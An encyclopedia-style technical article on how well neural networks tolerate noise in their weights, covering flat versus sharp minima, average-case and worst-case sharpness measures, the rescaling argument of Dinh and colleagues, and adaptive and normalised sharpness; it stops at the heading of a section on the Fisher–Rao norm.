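# Robustness of neural networks to parameter perturbations and its link to generalisation

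## What it means for a network to tolerate noise in its weights

Robustness to parameter perturbations is how well a trained neural network keeps its performance when its weights change slightly. It is also called noise tolerance, because researchers usually change the weights by adding random noise. They study it mostly because the networks that best tolerate noise often make the fewest errors on data they were not trained on, an observation researchers have argued over since the 1990s.

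A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine which function it computes. A small image classifier has around a million of them. Training begins with random weights. An algorithm, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, then adjusts them in many small steps, each using a small batch of examples, to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The training examples already come with answers, so what matters is how well the network does on new ones. To estimate this, researchers set some data aside for testing. CIFAR-10, which many experiments in this field use, holds 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A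 network generalises if it also does well on the test images.

### Why generalisation needs explaining

It is not obvious that a network that fits its training data should also do well on new data. A network often has far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the training data, including settings that amount to memorising it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, without changing the training settings. An Inception-type network with 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random labels but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, but it scored between 85.75% and 89.31% on the test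 set, depending on which standard aids to generalisation were on. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels.

Perfect training accuracy is therefore compatible with a test error of 11% or of 90%. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why this troubles classical learning theory. The theory guarantees that test error will stay close to training error if the set of functions that training can reach is small enough. A set that contains a fit to any labels is not small in the required sense, so the guarantee does not apply. Plenty of networks still generalise well, but according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), bounds based only on the architecture are usually too weak, and an informative bound must also consider other factors, such as the geometry of the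 data or the training algorithm's bias towards certain solutions.

Zhang and colleagues changed the data, so the difference in their results could come from the data. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* avoids this problem by training two networks of the same design, from the same initial weights, on the same correctly labelled photographs of house numbers. For one of them, the loss included an extra term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both networks ended up classifying every training image correctly, but the normally trained one got 97.1% of the test images right and the other got 28.2%. So bad solutions to the real problem exist, and ordinary training somehow avoids them. The loss also rose much more steeply around the network trained with the extra term when the weights moved. Noise tolerance may therefore be what sets good solutions apart, and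 it is convenient to measure because it requires no test data.

### The basic experiment

Here, w is the full list of a network's weights, and L(w) is the network's loss on the training data.

1. Train a network in the usual way and record L(w).
2. For every weight, draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and add it to that weight. Call the list of random numbers ε.
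3. Without any further training, measure the loss again. The damage from this draw is L(w + ε) − L(w).
4. Go back to the original weights, repeat with fresh draws, and average the damage, since a single draw may be lucky or unlucky.
5. Do the same for a range of σ, which gives a curve of damage against noise size.
6. Produce such curves for other networks and compare them with the networks' test errors.

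Many studies record accuracy instead of loss. Accuracy is less sensitive, since it changes only when the noise pushes an image across the boundary between two labels. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and tested it with weight noise at seventeen values of σ from 0.0001 to 1, with ten draws at each. At σ = 0.01, its average accuracy fell to 67%. Under the same noise, a simple classifier that labels an image by its nearest neighbours, using the features from the network's last hidden layer, was still right 84% of the time. Much of the loss in accuracy thus seems to arise in the final layer, which turns features into labels, and a single accuracy figure for the whole network does not show this.

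*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) tests five ready-made ImageNet classifiers at eight fixed, increasing levels of weight noise, σ. For each classifier, it reports the smallest σ that lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points on 5,000 validation images.

| Classifier | Accuracy without noise | Smallest σ that costs ten points | Accuracy at that σ |
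|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.20% | 0.001 | 31.68% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 76.96% | 0.002 | 0.08% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.48% | 0.01 | 41.20% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.74% | 0.01 | 40.70% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.80% | 0.02 | 19.68% |

Accuracy collapses abruptly as noise increases. RepVGG-A2 lost fewer than ten points at σ = 0.001, but at twice that noise it did no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are almost equally accurate, yet the noise needed to break them differs tenfold, and the most tolerant of the five networks is among the least accurate. The table therefore suggests that noise tolerance does not track accuracy across every collection of networks, but the test is weak. Alkhatib and colleagues used a single random seed and a coarse set of noise sizes. The five designs may also have weights of different sizes, so σ = 0.01 could be a slight change to one network and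 a drastic one to another. A fairer comparison would keep the design fixed and vary the training.

### Flat and sharp minima

Most of the literature describes noise tolerance through the shape of the loss. If a network had only one weight, its training loss could be plotted as a curve against the value of that weight. Training moves the weight downhill to the bottom of a valley, called a minimum. The curve might have two valleys of equal depth, one wide and one narrow. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) sketches such a curve and repeats an informal definition from 1997, in which the loss varies slowly over a relatively large neighbourhood of a flat minimum but climbs rapidly within a small neighbourhood of a sharp one.

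Near the bottom of a valley at w₀, the loss is roughly L(w₀) + a(w − w₀)², where a larger a means a narrower valley. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to w₀ then raises the loss by about aσ² on average. Two networks with the same training loss can therefore respond very differently to noise. With σ = 0.1, the average rise is 0.01 if a = 1 and 1.0 if a = 100.

Flatness might help on new data for a similar reason. Test data give a slightly different loss curve from training data. If the test curve were simply the training curve moved sideways by 0.1, the loss would rise by 0.01 for a network at the bottom of the wide valley and by 1.0 for one at the bottom of the narrow valley, the same increases as with the noise. But new data might raise or bend the curve instead of shifting it, and any shift might be larger for the wide valley than for the narrow one.

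Real networks also have many directions in which their weights can change. Keskar and colleagues compared networks trained on small batches with networks trained on very large ones. Nearly all had close to 100% training accuracy, but the large-batch networks scored up to five points lower on test data and had converged to sharper minima. Even at those minima, the loss rose steeply only within a small part of the weight space, for example 5% of it, and was relatively flat in most other directions. Random noise is spread over all directions, so testing with it can miss most of the steepness that a deliberate search would find. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, call the link between flatness and generalisation a widely discussed heuristic and caution that in many networks one can rescale the weights to change the curvature at will without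 changing the function.

### What noise tolerance is not

Weight noise changes the network itself, while input noise changes only the data it receives, such as a photograph. If f(x; w) is the output of a network with weights w on input x, weight noise gives f(x; w + ε) and input noise gives f(x + δ; w). *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), an often-cited study of thousands of image classifiers, measures sensitivity to inputs by the size of the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes per small change in each input. Networks with a small Jacobian near the training data tended to generalise better. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) reports a similar result for random input noise. The word "robustness" in a title does not mean that a paper covers weight noise, since *Robustness of neural networks to random noise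 perturbations of their inputs* (2026) defines it for inputs only.

Results about input noise do not carry over to weight noise, or vice versa, because only sensitivity to weight noise depends on how a network computes its function. Sensitivity to input noise depends on the function alone, as *Synaptic balancing* (2021) points out for recurrent networks. Alkhatib and colleagues illustrate the difference with the two-weight model f(x) = a·b·x. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 100, b = 0.01 compute the same function, so they react identically to any change in x. But adding 0.1 to b changes the output at x = 1 by 0.1 with the first setting and by 10 with the second.

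There is also confusion about whether noise tolerance is supposed to predict test error or the generalisation gap. Test error is the share of wrong answers on test data. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, and Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure how good either error is in absolute terms. A classifier that calls every CIFAR-10 image a frog is wrong on 90% of both the training and the test images, so its gap is zero. The network that memorised random labels is also wrong on about 90% of the test images, but its gap is about 90 points. A little noise hardly changes the loss of a plain multi-layer network whose weights are all close to zero, but this network gives nearly the same output for every image, so it is useless as a classifier and has almost no gap. A measure of noise tolerance could therefore predict the gap well and the test error badly.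 The gap equals the test error when training error is zero, as in many experiments on image classifiers, but not in networks that underfit or in language models, whose training loss stays well above zero.

Finally, the basic experiment adds noise to a finished network, with no later training to repair the damage. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training continues. They copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both versions to the end on identical batches. They then measured how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two final sets of weights, where a large rise means that the versions ended in different valleys. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to cause a large rise. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through, and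 from the halfway point only very large ones, a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, still mattered. This experiment measures how sensitive the course of training is to small changes, and the two final networks can perform equally well even when they end in different valleys. Noise can also be added to the weights during training to make networks generalise better, a method that *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) traces to work from 1996, but noise tolerance is a property measured after training.

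### Predicting, causing and explaining

"Noise tolerance goes with generalisation" can mean three things, each needing different evidence. The weakest claim is that noise tolerance predicts generalisation, so that the more tolerant networks in a set tend to have lower test error. A correlation can establish this, but only for that set. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that among networks trained with different batch sizes, those in larger, flatter valleys had higher test accuracy. When they varied the amount of training data instead, the networks trained on more data generalised far better but sat in smaller, sharper valleys of the loss on the small training set. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, also warn against treating flatness as a universal proxy for generalisation.

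If noise tolerance causes generalisation, then making a network more tolerant while leaving everything else that matters unchanged should lower its test error. No ranking of networks can show this, because smaller batches, for instance, might produce tolerance and low test error by separate routes. Göring and colleagues had the same concern about a different property, the tendency of images of one class to lie close together in a network's hidden layers. They tested it by adding a penalty that pushed such images apart. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. An experiment on noise tolerance also needs to change the property directly, and it has the same difficulty as theirs, because a penalty strong enough to change one property of a network usually changes others as well.

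Explaining why trained networks generalise takes more than showing that noise tolerance has an effect. Fan and colleagues split the standard account into two assumptions: that tolerant minima generalise better, and that gradient descent is biased towards finding them. Without a reason for the second, the account doesn't explain why ordinary training works. The first needs an argument too. Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that many recent theories pick out an appealing property of individual networks and call it simplicity, without a theorem linking it to generalisation. "Flatness" could easily be used in the same way. A successful intervention wouldn't be enough either. If a method that raises noise tolerance cuts test error from 5% to 4%, then tolerance probably has some effect, but the fall from 90% to 5% may have had another cause.

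## How noise tolerance is measured

All three claims require a measure of noise tolerance, but researchers use "sharpness" to refer to several different measures. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) warns about this in its glossary before settling on one definition. The choice matters because two reasonable measures can rank the same networks in opposite orders.

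### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

The basic experiment leads directly to average-case sharpness, the mean rise in training loss under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

S_avg(σ) = E[L(w + ε)] − L(w)

Here E stands for the mean over many draws of the noise ε. Worst-case sharpness replaces the random draws with a search for the most damaging change. It is the largest rise in loss over all changes δ whose length is at most ρ:

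S_max(ρ) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

The length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. For both measures, a low value means high noise tolerance.

When the perturbations are small, both reduce to simple properties of the loss. For a network with p weights, the Hessian H is a p × p table of second derivatives, and the gradient g is the list of the p slopes. A small change δ then gives

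L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

The last term can always be written as a sum of separate contributions from p perpendicular directions in weight space. If δ moves the weights a distance dᵢ along direction i, the term equals ½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + … + λₚdₚ²). The numbers λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and each is the curvature of the loss along its direction. Their sum is the trace, tr(H).

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the curvature term remains. Gaussian noise moves the weights along each direction by a random distance whose square is σ² on average, which gives

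S_avg(σ) ≈ (σ²/2) · tr(H)

For a single valley with loss a(w − w₀)², the second derivative is 2a and the formula gives back the rise of aσ². In the worst case, the squared distances can add up to at most ρ². The most damaging way to use that allowance is to put all of it into the direction with the largest curvature, λ_max:

S_max(ρ) ≈ (ρ²/2) · λ_max

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) proves both results in a more general form that scales the perturbation of each weight by the weight's size. It also covers points away from a minimum, where many networks end up because training stops early. The average hardly changes there, because a draw ε is exactly as likely as −ε and the slope term gᵀε cancels. A worst-case search can go straight up the slope and gain ρ‖g‖. This gain shrinks in proportion to ρ, while the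 curvature term shrinks with ρ², so the slope dominates once ρ is small enough. With a gradient of length 0.1 and a largest curvature of 10, the slope contributes 0.0001 at ρ = 0.001 and the curvature at most 0.000005. Worst-case sharpness at such a point measures how steep the loss is, which is a poor guide to the width of any valley. For this reason, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 in which they kept only networks with at most 1% training error.

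### An example in 50 dimensions

Suppose two networks with 50 weights each are both at a minimum, and the quadratic approximation is exact. Network A has one direction with curvature 100, one with curvature 1 and 48 with no curvature. Network B has curvature 10 in all 50 directions. The traces of their Hessians are 101 and 500, and the largest eigenvalues are 100 and 10.

| Perturbation | Rise in loss, A | Rise in loss, B |
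|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1, average | 0.505 | 2.5 |
| Worst change of length 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Worst change of length 0.71 | 25 | 2.5 |

Network A tolerates random noise in its weights better than network B does, but it is more vulnerable to a deliberate attack on them. A's loss rises steeply in only one direction, which random noise mostly misses but an attack finds by searching.

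Although σ and ρ are both 0.1 in the first two rows, the perturbations are not the same size. A vector of fifty random numbers with standard deviation 0.1 typically has length 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71. In a network with a million weights, noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of about 10. In the last row, the worst-case search uses perturbations of the same length as the noise. The result for B equals the average, because perturbations of that length have the same effect in every direction, while the result for A is about 50 times the average.

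The shape of the search region also affects the result. Some researchers let each weight change independently by up to ρ, making the region a box instead of a ball. If the directions of curvature in A and B align with individual weights, the worst change in a box with ρ = 0.1 moves all 50 weights by 0.1. The rises are then 0.505 for A and 2.5 for B, and the worst-case measure agrees with the average.

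Such reversals also occur in trained networks, at least very simple ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 networks that multiply each input by two weights in succession, and found that the trace and the largest eigenvalue, both adjusted for the size of the weights, could rank them in opposite orders. Real image classifiers resemble A more than B. In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026) computed the eigenvalues layer by layer and found a great many near zero and a few large ones, with a group in between in some layers. They argue that the trace and the largest eigenvalue each reflect only part of this spectrum, and propose measuring how unevenly the curvature is spread over the directions. Their measure ranks A as sharper than B. But it depends only on proportions, so multiplying every curvature by ten would leave it unchanged but increase the damage from noise tenfold. It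 therefore does not measure noise tolerance, though it may still predict generalisation.

### The size of the noise

The Hessian describes the loss only very close to the weights at which it is computed. Consider two networks with a single weight w, one with loss 0.1w² and the other with loss w⁴. The second has no curvature at its minimum. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to the weight at the minimum raises the loss by an average of 0.001 in the first network and 0.0003 in the second, so the second looks more tolerant. With σ = 1, the average rises are 0.1 and 3, so the first looks more tolerant.

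In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which the size of the noise mattered far more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. They trained about 50 networks for each combination of design, optimiser and data set. Among pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and a smaller weight norm (the length of the vector of all weights), they counted how often that network still had the larger generalisation gap. For a VGG13 image classifier without batch normalisation (layers that standardise signals inside a network), this happened in 61.0% of pairs with the trace and 59.0% with the largest eigenvalue. With versions of both measures that use large perturbations, scaled to half of each weight's size, the figures fell to 3.0% and 5.6%. The improvement was smaller for a WideResNet without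 batch normalisation, where using the large-noise version of the trace lowered the figure from 51.0% to 40.0%.

Changing the radius can even reverse the sign of the correlation between sharpness and test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of networks that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one version of worst-case sharpness had a correlation with test error of −0.36 at a radius of 0.001, −0.05 at 0.002 and 0.25 at 0.004. Testing only the smallest of these radii would have suggested that sharper networks generalise better.

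Instead of choosing a noise size, one can fix the amount of damage and find the perturbation size that causes it. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) searched for the largest perturbation that keeps a network's training error at or below 10%, once with random noise and once with worst-case changes. They used the inverse of that size as a measure of sharpness. Alkhatib and colleagues similarly compared ImageNet classifiers by the smallest σ that lowers accuracy by ten points. This approach avoids testing every network at a single noise size that leaves some intact and reduces others to guessing. However, the damage threshold must still be chosen, and it affects how two networks rank if their curves of damage against noise size cross.

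### What to record, and on which data

Noise tolerance can be measured by the change in a network's loss, accuracy or raw outputs, and these measures can disagree. Changes in the outputs reveal damage that accuracy misses because the top label stays the same, and measuring them doesn't require labels. Test prediction variance, for example, is the spread of a noisy network's predictions on test inputs. Instead of running a test, one can also calculate a guarantee. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how far the margin between two classes, the difference between their output scores, can move when every weight in a layer changes by at most ε. For the final layer, the limit is 2ε times the sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. If that sum is 20 and ε is 0.05, the margin can move by at most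 2, so a network that puts the right class ahead by 3 keeps its answer. For an earlier layer, the bound also includes a factor for the weights of each later layer, so in a deep network it can be much larger than any change that actually occurs.

Most studies measure the loss on training data, so that they make their predictions before seeing any test results. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, ask which measures predict performance on blurred or otherwise corrupted images. They compute every measure from the original CIFAR-10 training set before they evaluate any network on the corrupted images.

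"Training data" can mean the original images or the randomly altered copies that many networks learn from, which may have shifted colours or rotations. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness on the originals and, as a check, on altered copies. The results were nearly the same for small noise and differed more for large noise. At the largest noise radius, sharpness measured on the altered copies had a correlation of −0.74 with test error.

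### Sharpness over small subsets of examples

A worst-case search can find the one weight change that most raises the loss on the whole training set, or it can find a separate change for each small batch of m examples and average the increases to get the sharpness. Suppose that increasing one weight by δ raises the loss on one image by δ and lowers it on another by δ, and that the search can change the weight by at most ρ. Any single change leaves the average loss over the two images the same, so the worst-case sharpness is zero. With m = 1, the search can increase the weight for one image and decrease it for the other, so the sharpness is ρ.

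A smaller m therefore never lowers the worst-case value, provided that the batches together cover the same examples. It also brings back the slope term, because the slope for a single batch generally isn't zero at a minimum of the full training loss, even though the slopes for different batches cancel there. The choice of m doesn't affect average-case sharpness, since averaging over batches and noise gives the same result in either order.

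Foret and colleagues, who introduced sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the loss at the worst nearby weights, suggested that sharpness predicts generalisation better when it is computed over small batches of m examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues found little sign of this on CIFAR-10 with m set to 16, 32, 64 and 128. The sharpness values changed slightly, but their relation to test error stayed the same. They didn't test the whole training set as a single batch, so their results don't rule out a difference between small batches and all the data.

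### How researchers compute sharpness, and what it costs

Measuring average-case sharpness requires only repeated forward passes, in which the network computes its outputs with noisy weights. The number of noise draws required depends on the network. In the 50-dimensional example with σ = 0.1, half of all draws raise the loss of network A by less than about 0.23, but one in twenty raises it by more than 1.9, because the increase depends almost entirely on how far the noise moves the weights in a single direction. For network B, most draws raise the loss by between 1.5 and 3.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 100 draws for each of eight batches of training images.

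To estimate worst-case sharpness, they used gradient ascent. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss, and brings them back to the edge of the permitted region if they have left it. The result can depend heavily on the step size, so they used a method that halves the step when progress stalls. Twenty steps were enough in their tests, since using up to 200 made no visible difference. The ascent may still stop at a local maximum, so its result is a lower bound on the true worst case.

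The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, too many to compute in full. Fortunately, the product Hv of the Hessian with a list of numbers v is much cheaper. It is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, and software can calculate it without ever storing H. Two standard methods, both of which Cheng and colleagues use, rely on this:

- **Hutchinson's estimate of the trace.** Draw a list v in which each entry is randomly +1 or −1, and compute vᵀHv. The diagonal entries of H each contribute their full value, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. The other entries appear with random signs and cancel on average. The mean over many draws is therefore the trace.
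- **Lanczos iteration for the largest eigenvalue.** Start with a random v and multiply it by H again and again. In network A, each multiplication enlarges the part of v along the steepest direction by a factor of 100 and leaves the part along the second direction unchanged, so v soon points almost entirely in the steepest direction. Lanczos combines the results of all the multiplications to reach an accurate answer in fewer steps.

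Even these methods are difficult to use on large models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, report that the search for the largest eigenvalue can take hundreds of iterations and may fail to converge. The search also requires second derivatives, which the fast attention routines in language models often lack. Most studies have therefore been limited to models with around ten million weights.

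Their alternative finds the smallest step size η at which moving in the direction of the current training step would raise the loss. The sharpness is then 2/η. They double or halve a first guess until the answer lies between two values, then narrow the interval, which usually takes five or six forward passes in total. They used this method to track language models with up to seven billion weights. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the measure is an average of the curvatures, weighted by how much of the squared gradient lies in each direction. If the gradient of network A were divided equally between its two curved directions, the measure would give 50.5, about half the largest eigenvalue. It is a good way to monitor training, but it tests only one direction and is undefined at an exact minimum, where there is no training step to follow.

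### Why confident classifiers look flat

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right class. With two classes, it equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin of the right class. Suppose m = αu, where u comes from the earlier layers and α is a weight in the last layer. The network is right whenever u is positive, for any positive α. With u = 2, raising α from 1 to 5 reduces the loss from 0.127 to 0.00005. The curvature of the loss with respect to u falls from 0.105 to 0.0011, even though noise in u now changes the output five times as much. As α grows further, both the loss and its curvature approach zero.

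If a classifier gets every training image right, multiplying its outputs by a large number will therefore make it look almost perfectly flat. Its test error stays the same, and so does the amount of noise in u needed to change an answer. Ordinary training can have the same effect, because once all the answers are right, it can lower the loss further by enlarging the outputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness, which scales the perturbations to the size of each weight, has this problem too.

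To remedy this, they normalise the outputs before computing the loss, following a 2020 proposal. For each image, they divide the output scores by the standard deviation of those scores across the classes. The scores (4, 0, −4) and (40, 0, −40) both become about (1.22, 0, −1.22), so the scale no longer matters. However, the normalised loss is not the one that training minimised. With ten classes, it can't fall below about 0.28 even for a perfect classifier. The trained weights also need not be at a minimum of the normalised loss, so the slope term may return in worst-case measurements.

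Normalisation can change a study's conclusion. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that average-case sharpness at their smallest noise size had a rank correlation of 0.46 with test error when they normalised the outputs and −0.55 when they didn't. Flatter networks therefore appeared to generalise better with normalisation and worse without it. Normalisation can also have the opposite effect. Among similar networks first trained on a larger image collection, the correlation for worst-case sharpness at the smallest radius was −0.49 with normalisation and −0.13 without it.

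## Networks that compute the same function but differ in noise tolerance

Rescaling a classifier's weights can change its sharpness without changing any of its outputs. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue that flatness, as then defined, cannot explain why networks generalise.

### The rescaling argument

The argument is about networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

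1. If the input of a ReLU grows by a positive factor α, its output grows by the same factor.
2. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing all those in the next layer by α therefore leaves the function alone. The network gives the same output for every input, so its test error stays the same too.
3. The curvature of the loss does change. Rescaling divides the second derivatives within the enlarged layer by α² and multiplies those within the shrunken layer by α².
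4. Unless the Hessian at a minimum is entirely zero, some choice of α therefore makes its trace and its largest eigenvalue as large as one likes.

Suppose network P has a lower test error than network Q and is also flatter. Rescaling P's weights can make it sharper than Q without changing its predictions. So raw sharpness, which is measured by perturbing all weights by the same amount regardless of their size, cannot determine test error by itself, and a low test error does not require a flat minimum. Dinh and colleagues deny that better generalisation follows from flatness alone, but not that the flat minima found by ordinary training have tended to generalise better.

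Switching to another of the usual definitions of sharpness doesn't help much. If the Hessian of a deep network has r non-zero eigenvalues, rescaling can make at least r − n of them arbitrarily large, where n is the number of weights in the smallest layer, so the network can become sharp in many directions. Rescaling can also increase worst-case sharpness with radius ρ by shrinking one layer until its length is ρ. A perturbation of that size can then set the whole layer to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the volume of the region in which the loss stays low is infinite at every minimum, because the region contains all the rescaled copies, so this volume can't be used to compare minima. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with one measure that Keskar and colleagues had used, a worst-case search confined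 to a random subspace of the weights.

### A worked example with two weights

Take a network with two weights in a row, a single training input of 1 and a target output of 1. Its output is w₁w₂, and its loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Noise ε₁ and ε₂ in the weights changes the output by w₂ε₁ + w₁ε₂ + ε₁ε₂. Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives the mean rise in loss:

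½[σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴]

| Perturbation | Rise in loss at (1, 1) | Rise in loss at (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1, average | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Worst change of length 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian noise at 10% of each weight's size, average | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If noise with σ = 0.1 is added to both weights of the network (10, 0.1), the first weight multiplies the noise in the second by ten. If the noise is instead proportional to each weight, the two networks respond to it identically.

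Rescaling can increase this network's sharpness without limit but can't reduce it below a positive minimum. At (a, 1/a), the trace of the Hessian is a² + 1/a², which is at least 2. In a longer chain of L weights whose product is 1, the largest curvature is at least L. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) uses such a chain to explain why its lower bound on sharpness grows in proportion to depth.

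The Hessian at (1, 1) has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising one weight while lowering the other, which to first order is a rescaling. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that some of a loss surface's flatness comes from how the weights represent the function rather than from the function itself.

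Dinh and colleagues also argue more broadly that the choice of parameters is a matter of convention, and that any smooth change of parameters can alter the curvature. If a program stored u = w/100 instead of w, the curvature with respect to u would be 10,000 times as large. Flatness therefore has meaning only for a stated choice of parameters. The remedies that follow mostly keep the usual weights and try to remove only the ambiguity caused by rescaling.

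The simplest remedy is to report the size of the weights alongside the sharpness. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) penalises both, and argues that the combination is more robust because simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other. The combination still depends on rescaling, since changing the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) multiplies both the trace and the squared length of the weights by about 50.

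### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, instead let the permitted perturbation depend on the weights, as in the last row of the table. Their adaptive sharpness is

max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with √(Σ(δᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ ρ

In the average-case version, the noise in weight i has standard deviation σ|wᵢ|, and the mean rise in loss near a minimum is about (σ²/2)·Σwᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Rescaling multiplies wᵢ² by a factor and divides Hᵢᵢ by the same factor, so the sum stays the same. For the worst case, Kwon and colleagues prove that every permitted change to the original weights has a counterpart at the rescaled weights with the same loss. Their proof covers rescaling single neurons as well as whole layers.

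One experiment compared networks trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, dropout rates and amounts of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. The rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.174 for ordinary worst-case sharpness and 0.636 for the adaptive version. Most of the improvement seems to come from weight decay. When only weight decay varied, switching to the adaptive version raised the correlation from −0.297 to 0.534. The correlation hardly changed when only batch size varied (0.667 to 0.696) or only learning rate varied (0.563 to 0.577), and it fell from 0.102 to −0.092 when only dropout varied. This makes sense because weight decay directly changes the size of the weights. Larger tests, especially on transformers, have been much less favourable to adaptive sharpness.

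Adaptive sharpness adds no noise to a weight of exactly zero, however steep the loss is along it. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each weight's size for numerical stability, which makes the measure only approximately invariant to rescaling. The loss may also be unaffected by certain shifts in the biases, the constants that a network adds to the inputs of its neurons. A measure that ignores such shifts has to perturb every bias by a fixed amount. But rescaling a layer also rescales its biases, so fixed noise makes the measure depend on the scale of those parameters again.

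### Normalised sharpness

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, start from a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the test error of a noisy network by its training error plus a penalty. More noise raises the training error but lowers the penalty. If each layer l gets the amount of noise that balances the two, what remains is a sum over layers that they call matrix-normalised sharpness:

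Σ √(‖W_l‖² · H_l)

Here ‖W_l‖² is the sum of the squared weights in the layer, and H_l is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights. Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) get a value of 2.

Matrix-normalised sharpness accounts for the rescaling of whole layers but not of single neurons. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights (1, 1), a single input of 1 and a target of 2. With the loss equal to half the squared error, its matrix-normalised sharpness is 4. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten changes the incoming weights to (10, 1) and the outgoing weights to (0.1, 1). The network still computes the same function, but its sharpness rises to 20.2.

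Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore give every row i and every column j of a weight matrix its own noise factor, sᵢ and tⱼ. The normalised sharpness of the matrix is the lowest value that any choice of these factors can give to

Σ [Hᵢⱼ(sᵢtⱼ)² + Wᵢⱼ²/(sᵢtⱼ)²]

The first term is the damage from the noise and the second is the penalty, with the bound's trade-off constant set to ½. The problem is convex in the logarithms of the factors, so gradient descent can solve it. In the example with two hidden neurons, the total is 8 before and after the rescaling.

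They tested the measure on image classifiers trained with different shares of random labels, using 100 classifiers for each combination of design and data set. For Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, the measure's correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.71 for the trace of the Hessian. It is easier to tell networks that memorised random labels from networks that learned real ones than to rank networks trained on the same correct labels. The method uses only the diagonal of the Hessian and sets negative entries to zero. It also assumes, as Kwon and colleagues note, that the network is at a point where the gradient is zero. Biases and the scaling parameters in normalisation layers effectively receive no noise.

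### The Fisher–Rao norm

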